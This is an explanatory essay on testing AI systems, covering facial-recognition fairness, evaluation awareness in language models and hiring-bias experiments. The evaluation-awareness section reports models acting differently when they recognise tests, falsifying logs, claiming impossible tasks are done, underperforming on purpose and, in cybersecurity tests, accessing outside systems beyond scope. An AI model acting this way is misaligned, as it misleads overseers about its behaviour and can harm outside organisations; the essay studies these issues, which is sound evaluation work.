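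Fairness also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match if those pictures reflected the people whom police arrest. Black women made up 4% of the top false matches without a threshold and 9% at a threshold of 0.70, although they accounted for only 1% of arrests among the groups in the calculation. But only 13% of searches returned anyone at that threshold, so a Black woman was the top false match in about 1.2% of searches instead of 4%. An official could therefore call the threshold worse for Black women because it more than doubled their share of the false matches, or better because it cut the share of all searches that falsely matched them by about 70%.

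### Can anyone test an institution?

A developer might reasonably object that this view gives them nothing to test, because a company that sells a model to hundreds of organisations cannot predict how each will set the threshold, train its staff or handle complaints. Selbst and colleagues agree that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They recommend analysing at least one social element alongside the technical one, such as the judge as well as the risk score, and stating which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.

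Defenders of the view can also point out that organisations already test the configured system, meaning the model together with its settings, instructions and users. Amsterdam did this in a pilot of its welfare model, and auditors did it in 2026 with a hiring system. Before release, a developer can run a trial like the one on medical advice, giving the model to a few hundred typical users and scoring their decisions instead of the model's answers. This costs much more than a benchmark, but no more than many companies spend on market research.

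Police forces can run such checks too. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported this in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) and has been auditing how forces use the technology.

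Audits work only if the auditor gets the relevant information. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in the national database's software only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for an independent watchdog.

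Slow effects are harder to test, because a three-month pilot will not show what happens to borrowers over three years. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a partial solution. A developer defines a measure of delayed impact, such as the later change in a borrower's credit score, and the training method looks for the most accurate model that keeps this impact within set limits. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which a bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up and then chooses the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores. Both methods need a reliable estimate of how decisions affect people later, which a new lender would not have.

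The strongest version of the institutional view understates how much the model matters. If the police software had produced equal false positive rates across groups at every threshold, no choice of threshold could have made those rates unequal. The Home Office has bought a replacement and says independent tests found that it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Police would still need to use one of those settings, and they could not copy a threshold from another product, because each company's software calculates similarity scores in its own way. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory had earlier found no significant differences in software from the Japanese company NEC at a threshold of 0.6, but the same number could give different results in the replacement.

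Organisations also have to repeat these tests whenever they change the configuration. An auditor who tested the national database's software in the weeks when the higher threshold applied would have found much less bias than one who tested the same software a month later.

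## The view that models behave differently when tested

An auditor who tests the right configuration can still be misled if the system detects the test and behaves differently from how it would in real use, because the results will then be accurate only for the test. An exam-style question or an oddly convenient set of files may be enough for a language model to detect that it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness can take several forms. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer or chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer). It may also mention that it is probably being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a model recognises a test, that it mentions the test, and that it changes its behaviour because of it.

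### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. It therefore misbehaves in 2% of test conversations (20% × 10%) and 8% of real ones (80% × 10%), or four times as often in real use.

The error can also go the other way, if a model takes less care when it thinks nothing is at stake. The second row of this table shows such a model, with the same ability to recognise tests:

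| | Misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test | Misbehaves when it thinks the task is real | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful in tests | 0% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Less careful in tests | 15% | 5% | 13% | 7% |

Let *h* be the share of tests that the model recognises and *f* the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let *r* be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks a task is real and *t* its rate when it thinks it is in a test. If tests and real conversations are otherwise alike, then

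rate in real use − rate in tests = (*h* − *f*) × (*r* − *t*).

This is 0.6 × 0.10, or 6 points, in the first row and −6 points in the second. The test is accurate if the model cannot tell tests from real use (*h* = *f*) or if its belief does not affect its behavior (*r* = *t*). The model's statements about tests are not part of the formula and matter only as evidence about the quantities in it.

### How well models recognise tests

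In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts of conversations and of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve language models acted as judges, answering several "probe questions" about a transcript, such as whether the interaction's main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model. Each answer counts as either "evaluation" or "deployment", and the transcript's score is the fraction of "evaluation" answers, so four out of five gives 0.8.

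The researchers then calculated each judge's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

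The 12 judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and its highest from Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, so part of that rise may be due to size rather than release date. Companies have released more capable models since.

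A question that mentions evaluations could make a judge more likely to call any transcript an evaluation. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. It doesn't correct for a question that raises some transcripts' scores more than others. The question's wording also affects the answers. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 usually answered "evaluation" when asked where the interaction came from, but almost never when asked about the motive for it. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions for each judge.

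They also warn that a transcript's score can depend on which model wrote it. In a separate experiment, six models each judged how closely transcripts from all six resembled real use. All the transcripts did come from real use, so the writer's identity should have explained none of the variance in the scores, but it explained 11.25%. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, mainly because of the model's writing style rather than the kinds of tasks people gave it.

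The source of the real-use transcripts can make a judge look better or worse at recognising tests than it is. If most of them come from Claude models, judges will give them low scores for resembling tests and so appear good at telling the two apart. Li and colleagues found that the choice of transcripts could change which model ranked higher. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family or, if that isn't possible, applying a statistical correction. The effect remained when a new model rewrote up to the last nine messages of an old conversation. This is a problem for deployment simulation, a proposed remedy in which an unreleased model answers past real conversations.

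### Recognition that models do not voice

Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having another language model search a chain of thought for remarks about tests. Such remarks became much more common while some models were in training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that they rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI, working with the research organisation Apollo Research, studied a stretch of o3's training meant to improve the model's abilities. During that stretch, the share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

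A fall in these remarks is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped recognising tests or only stopped mentioning them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite a striking case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute compared two versions of Claude Opus:

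| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A developer who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the problem had nearly gone away.

Researchers have looked in models' activations for signs that they recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internals can be inspected. They built a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to distinguish real chat messages from honesty benchmark questions. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's benchmark answers showed no sign in the text that the model was aware of being tested.

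This could mean that the models recognise tests without mentioning them. The probe may also have picked up stylistic differences between chat messages and benchmark questions, which need not lead a model to conclude that it is being tested. The correlation between how test-like the probe rated the questions and the models' mentions of tests was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well. However, when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the pattern the probe had found, models did mention tests more often, so the pattern has some connection to what they write.

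These studies lack a way to check whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Asking it afterwards does not reveal what it had worked out earlier. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, while leaving any mention of tests out of its reasoning. When they told the model that it was not in an evaluation, it used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers on every set of prompts in that comparison.

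The researchers then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of three interpretability methods had median AUROCs of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.72. On one of the four sets, none of the three did detectably better than chance. These results are discouraging, particularly because they come from the best of many versions.

The sign is an imperfect measure of whether the model recognizes a test. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests, unless the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. The model had apparently learned to react to the format of exam questions, but not to requests so blatantly harmful that they suggest a test. The methods might be better or worse at detecting when a model recognizes a test from such requests.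 The study covers only one model.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed or strengthened test-related patterns in the activations and safety-relevant behaviour changed. OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the chain of thought instead, as part of their work on training models not to scheme (pursue a hidden goal). According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing remarks about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

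Suppressing a pattern in the model's activations may disrupt other things the model uses it for, so a rise in bad behaviour could partly come from general damage to the model. Editing the text avoids this problem but misses anything the model did not write down.

OpenAI also tracked o3 from late in its abilities training, through its safety and alignment training, until its release. OpenAI counted remarks that showed "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task from outside the scenario. This category is broader than remarks about alignment tests.

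| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model falsifies a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Whether it claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
| Whether it underperforms when a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from o3 learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to think about the grader without writing it down. In the third row, metagaming and bad behaviour both increased. Over the earlier stretch of training, metagaming had also increased on several tests, while bad behaviour stayed about as common. A model that reasons about the grader therefore does not necessarily behave well, and it can also guess wrongly what the grader wants.

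Other results suggest a smaller effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. They also cite work showing that models often behave more safely in responses that mention a test. That correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment, since a blatantly harmful request makes a model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

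The size of the effect is unclear for the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong forum writer cheema (2026), examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic had one AI system use interpretability tools to review each transcript of a behavioural audit, and another score the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the two systems linked an internal belief about being tested to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

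cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In terms of the formula, the 43% suggests that *r* and *t* may differ, but not which is larger. The choices could have been minor, such as double-checking a file, or they could have decided whether the model passed. Anthropic could find out more by rerunning the same tasks with the belief suppressed and comparing the results.

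### Tests that make a model look more dangerous

Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions will have no consequences. The test would then exaggerate the danger, as in the second row of the first table.

Some recent incidents are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They might have held back if they had known this. But these were tests of hacking ability, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions, so a mistaken belief is only one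 possible cause. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an AI agent OpenAI was testing also hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its security skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed they were being tested. If they noticed, their better results may not mean that they would behave better in real use.

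Carelessness in simulations would also matter outside them, because models sometimes mistake real tasks for tests. The careless model in the first table misbehaves in 7% of real conversations, and three of those seven percentage points come from conversations it mistook for tests (20% × 15%). A developer would therefore be taking a risk by dismissing a bad result on the grounds that the model had recognized the test.

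### How one evaluator handles the problem

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do worse work than it could have done. Another language model played the human user and simulated the output of the assistant's tools.

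The researchers distinguished two sources of suspicion. Something in the environment might seem wrong to a model, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or the task itself might seem unusual, such as a request to help change another model's values. To make the environment more convincing, they copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

The researchers then took records of real work that the institute's staff had done with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. Because the tasks were the same, any difference a model detected had to come from the environment. When shown one real and one simulated transcript, most of the Claude models identified the simulation less often than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The comparison did not include GPT-5.

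Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests in the improved environment, and often gave as their reason that the tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real work. Souly and colleagues suggest that this kind of suspicion may be unavoidable but may also do less damage, because a model given the same sensitive tasks in real use would probably suspect a test there too. Both *h* and *f* in the formula would then be high, and the difference between them could still be small. This argument is a good one when models already do the tasks, but nobody can check it for tasks that no company has yet given to a model, because there are no real transcripts to compare.

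The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks openly, which limited the evidence on how they would behave if they agreed to help.

Without prompting, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. When a model became suspicious, the simulation could rewind the conversation and try another approach. Counting only the final version of each conversation would therefore have made suspicion look rarer, so Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the final versions and for all versions. They acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages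 research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

### Evaluation awareness in a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The argument relies partly on the company's tests of their behavior, and the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The report also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably reduce the harm if a model did misbehave.

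Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

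The review was also fairly brief, and METR expects to do future reviews on different terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

The argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a dangerous plan depends less on its good behaviour in tests, since it holds whatever the model intends. It still depends on measuring the model's capabilities correctly, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The argument will also stop working once models are capable enough to carry out such plans, and developers will then need better evidence about how their models behave outside tests.

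## Do bias fixes survive realistic detail? Hiring experiments with language models

Hiring is a good setting for testing whether bias fixes still work in realistic conditions, because researchers can add detail to a prompt one piece at a time and see when a fix stops working. The question also matters in practice because recruitment companies already use language models to screen candidates, and the easiest protection against bias is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender.

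### Two CVs that differ only in the name

Social scientists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them résumés that are the same except for the name, a method called a paired-résumé test. In a well-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Those with typically White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model thousands of times without taking up employers' time.

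In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates. The model made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 pairs. It called back only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. A recent field experiment with 108 large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

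Only the pairs with different decisions affect the gap, and they can cancel each other out. If GPT-3.5 had favoured the White name in 698 pairs and the Black name in another 698, the gap would have been zero, even though changing the name would still have changed the decision in 1,396 pairs.

A paired test also measures only the effect of the name. If a model marks candidates down for career breaks, and women have more of these breaks, women will do worse. The test will not show this because both CVs in a pair have the same breaks.

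### Early success with short prompts

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a loan or grant parole. A language model wrote a short description of each case, and the researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. In the hiring example, Claude was given a paragraph about an accountant with excellent grades and little experience, and asked whether the firm should make an offer.

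They recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A group's discrimination score is its average log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If his chance of a "yes" were 50%, a group with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance. Claude favoured women and non-white people, and was less favourable to older people. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt gave only a name.

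Instructions removed most of these differences. Some stated that discrimination was illegal, and others asked the model to think about how to avoid it before deciding.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites a second success, a 2023 study in which Veldanda and colleagues tried instructions on real CVs with changed names. Gao and colleagues describe the same study as finding no detectable bias by race or gender. If that is right, the instructions had little bias to remove.

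### What happened when researchers added an employer

Karvonen and Marks repeated both kinds of test and then made the prompts more realistic. They used three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3), all of which are now old. The real CVs came from 111 people in information technology. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

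- a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them
- a request to look for hidden assumptions, and to check whether a requirement that the candidate fails to meet is really necessary
- a long statement of fairness principles, which mentions that language models may favour one group even with good intentions.

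The realistic prompts added a company's name, such as Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its public careers page. Some also gave the job's location. Another addition was an instruction to be selective, with the information that the job had more than 200 applicants and that the model should accept only those in about the top 10%.

With the short prompts, the gap between Black and White candidates was close to zero. This table shows what happened to the commercial models, averaged over the four instructions:

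| Details in the prompt | Form of the answer | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| Meta's details | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| Meta's details and the selective rule | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

The open models changed in the same way. Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the researchers added details about Meta. The largest average gap was about 12 points, and some combinations of model, company text and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

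Karvonen and Marks tested whether the bias came from Meta's careers page, which mentions wanting people from all backgrounds. When they deleted every passage about diversity, the bias stayed about the same size. It also appeared with text from Palantir, a software company, for a job in Texas.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronoun changed. For one CV, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from military IT work would transfer to the company, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mostly military. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them. To detect the bias, an employer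 therefore has to compare decisions on the same CV with different names and pronouns.

### The share of candidates who get an interview

Karvonen and Marks conclude that anti-bias instructions are fragile. But part of the change may have occurred because candidates were accepted too easily with the short prompts. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates with the short prompts, but between 40% and 83% with the realistic ones. When a model accepts nearly everyone, even a real preference changes few decisions.

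Suppose a model always favours one group by 0.4 in log odds:

| Overall acceptance rate | Favoured group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.9% | 94.0% | 1.9 points |
| 80% | 83.0% | 76.6% | 6.4 points |
| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points |

The preference is the same in every row, but a tester who saw only the first row would call the model nearly unbiased. Bias is also hard to detect when a model rejects almost everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet did this under the selective rule, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model for that comparison.

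The lower acceptance rate probably explains only part of the wider gap. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates with the short prompts, where its gap was 2 points, and about 40% with the realistic ones, where its gap was 11. By a rough calculation, the same preference in log odds would have produced a gap of about 4 points at the lower rate, so the added text seems to have strengthened the preference as well as exposing it.

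In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found more evidence that yes-or-no answers can hide differences. They removed required qualifications from CVs for 14 jobs in India and asked four recent open models to judge the edited CVs. Removing two qualifications never made Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlist the candidate less often, but when the researchers asked it for a score out of 100 instead, the score fell in 13 of the 14 jobs. If an answer does not change when a candidate lacks required qualifications, it is unlikely to change with the candidate's name either.

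This doesn't make the short tests more useful to an employer that interviews one applicant in ten. Such an employer should test a model at that rate, or record scores or probabilities as Tamkin and colleagues did.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried internal mitigation. An instruction only asks the model not to use information about race, while this method tries to remove the information from the activations. It works in four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer of the network:

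1. Run the model on short invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues' study. Average the activations for the two groups, such as Black and White candidates, to get two lists of numbers, *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers which always vary a lot do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result, *u*, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
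3. Calculate where each group's average lies along that direction. This position is called a projection, written ⟨*r*, *u*⟩. The midpoint is *b* = (⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩) / 2.
4. When the model reads a real CV, replace every activation *v* with *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*. This moves its projection to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

Suppose the two groups' averages have projections of +2 and −1, so the midpoint is 0.5. If one candidate's activation has a projection of 3 and another's has −1.2, the method subtracts 2.5 from the first and adds 1.7 to the second. Both end up at 0.5, so later calculations cannot use this direction to tell the candidates apart, though they could still use traces of race in other directions.

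A simpler method sets every projection to zero. In the example, zero is closer to one group's average (−1) than to the other's (+2), so zero is not neutral. This method worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

With the midpoint method, the gaps in the realistic prompts were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method worked on real CVs even though the researchers had derived its directions from invented cases. It also worked when they replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group. Before the edit, the models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. This is good evidence that the method removed something more general than a reaction to certain names.

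The edit had some cost on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of broad knowledge:

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Bias correction, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of the changes in acceptance, can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups by raising the lower acceptance rate increases the overall rate by only 6 points. This model's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made it more lenient in general. An employer would have about a quarter more candidates to interview and would need to check whether the additional ones were any good.

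In an earlier, less successful attempt at internal mitigation, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed race information from two much smaller models. According to Karvonen and Marks, this reduced bias by about half but carried over poorly to prompts with a different template. The newer method has passed a harder test, but its developers tried it on only four models, two racial groups, two genders and CVs from one industry.

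Most employers also cannot use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations. People have that access for open models, but not for models they reach through a company's online service. OpenAI or Anthropic could apply the method to their own models, but their customers can change only the prompt, the CVs they send and what they do with the answers.

### Other tests of anti-bias instructions

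Several other studies found that instructions did little when a model read a full CV. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each candidate, the model read a job description, a CV and a transcript of interview answers. The eight models, from 2024 or earlier, generally rated women moderately higher than men and minority candidates moderately higher than White ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines did not change the pattern, and neither did replacing the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

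*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female names, and sent 43,200 requests to five models. Without an instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a scale from 1 to 10. When the models were told to disregard name and gender completely, the difference was 0.14 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so a different one might work better.

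A badly chosen instruction may even make bias worse. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) told older models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. They also tried asking the models for reasons. Neither approach reliably reduced bias, and with one of these prompts a Llama model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

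The same study shows why an employer should test every decision it gives to a model. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get the job, but most of the models offered them less pay. The average pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar, and the largest in any industry was 11 cents. A developer who saw only the hiring decisions might try to correct the preference for women and leave the lower pay offers in place.

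These studies add to the evidence that instructions often fail on realistic material. They do not show that the realistic detail causes the failure, because none of them compared the same instruction on short and detailed prompts. Karvonen and Marks did, so the causal claim still depends mostly on their experiment.

### Taking out the names

An employer that cannot edit the model can remove names from CVs before the model sees them. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this with an automatic filter, which found every name. Removing the names made the male and female versions of each CV identical, so the difference between men and women almost disappeared. This shows that the names had caused the difference in their test, but not that the models would treat real men and women equally, whose CVs differ in other ways.

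The filter replaced each name with a label indicating that a private person's name had been there, which unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the cases. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid this, but the researchers did not try one.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models could infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a CV without a name. They wrote CVs for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore and added languages, school activities, voluntary work and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested did so with high accuracy, inferring ethnicity from languages and gender from activities and hobbies.

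The researchers then had 18 models compare each of these CVs with a version that lacked the added section. The most successful group won about 6 or 7 percentage points more often than the least successful. Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and Indian and Malay candidates did worst. Asking the models for reasons slightly increased the average difference, but the effect varied between models and was not statistically significant.

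Some of the added details could be relevant to a job. For instance, a robotics club might suggest technical skill. But when only the stated languages differed, the CV with Chinese languages still won most often in all four models the researchers tested, even though they had excluded jobs that required a particular language. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they warn that their results measure how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination happens in real hiring.

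Real applications contain such clues too. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas applications, but models could still infer both. Removing these signs also made little difference to how often each group got a high rating.

### Which group does the bias favour?

Karvonen and Marks found that every gap favoured Black candidates and women. Tan and colleagues' results mostly favoured men from higher-ranked ethnic groups, so the first pattern can't be assumed to hold generally. The studies differed in their countries, ethnic groups, clues and models.

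Results also vary with the age of the model. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models without any anti-bias instruction. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White names. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of these models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

This could mean that developers are solving the problem, but the prompts gave only the employer's name, the job's title, location and date, and a short profile of the candidate. They had no text about the company's culture and no selective rule, so they were closer to the short prompts on which the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair. Running GPT-5.4-mini on the more detailed prompts would show whether it has improved.

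Roy and colleagues' audit from November 2026 compared surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference in scores. It also compared first names associated with five ethnic groups, four of them chosen using US data. Three of the four models showed no significant differences, but the paper's appendix lists 29 between groups for the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra. The introduction nevertheless reports "little or no bias" in any of the models.

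In one of these, Nemotron gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Whether this difference affects anyone depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 56 best reproduced the model's own yes-or-no decisions, and both candidates would pass it. A hospital with many applicants might set the cut-off at 80, and then only the candidate with a South Asian woman's name would pass.

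Averages can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The factual parts hardly changed with the name, but the sentence assessing how well the candidate suited the job varied more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases. No group consistently benefited. A second model's hiring decisions became less stable when it relied on these assessments, so a candidate could lose an interview because of a name even though the average gap was close to zero.

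Gao and colleagues' figures suggest how common such changes could be. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 percentage points, but it decided differently for the two names in about 15% of pairs. That works out at roughly 2,180 pairs in which only the Black name got a callback and 1,460 in which only the White name did. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, because swapping one White name for another might also change some decisions. Testers should also compare pairs of White names to check this.

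The order of the CVs can matter more than the candidate's name. When Roy and colleagues showed models two CVs at once, all four picked the stronger candidate more often if that CV came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covers hiring, lending and triage, reports that ties and preferences for one position had effects as large as the demographic bias under study. An employer that compares candidates in pairs should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

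### Testing a system that an employer really uses

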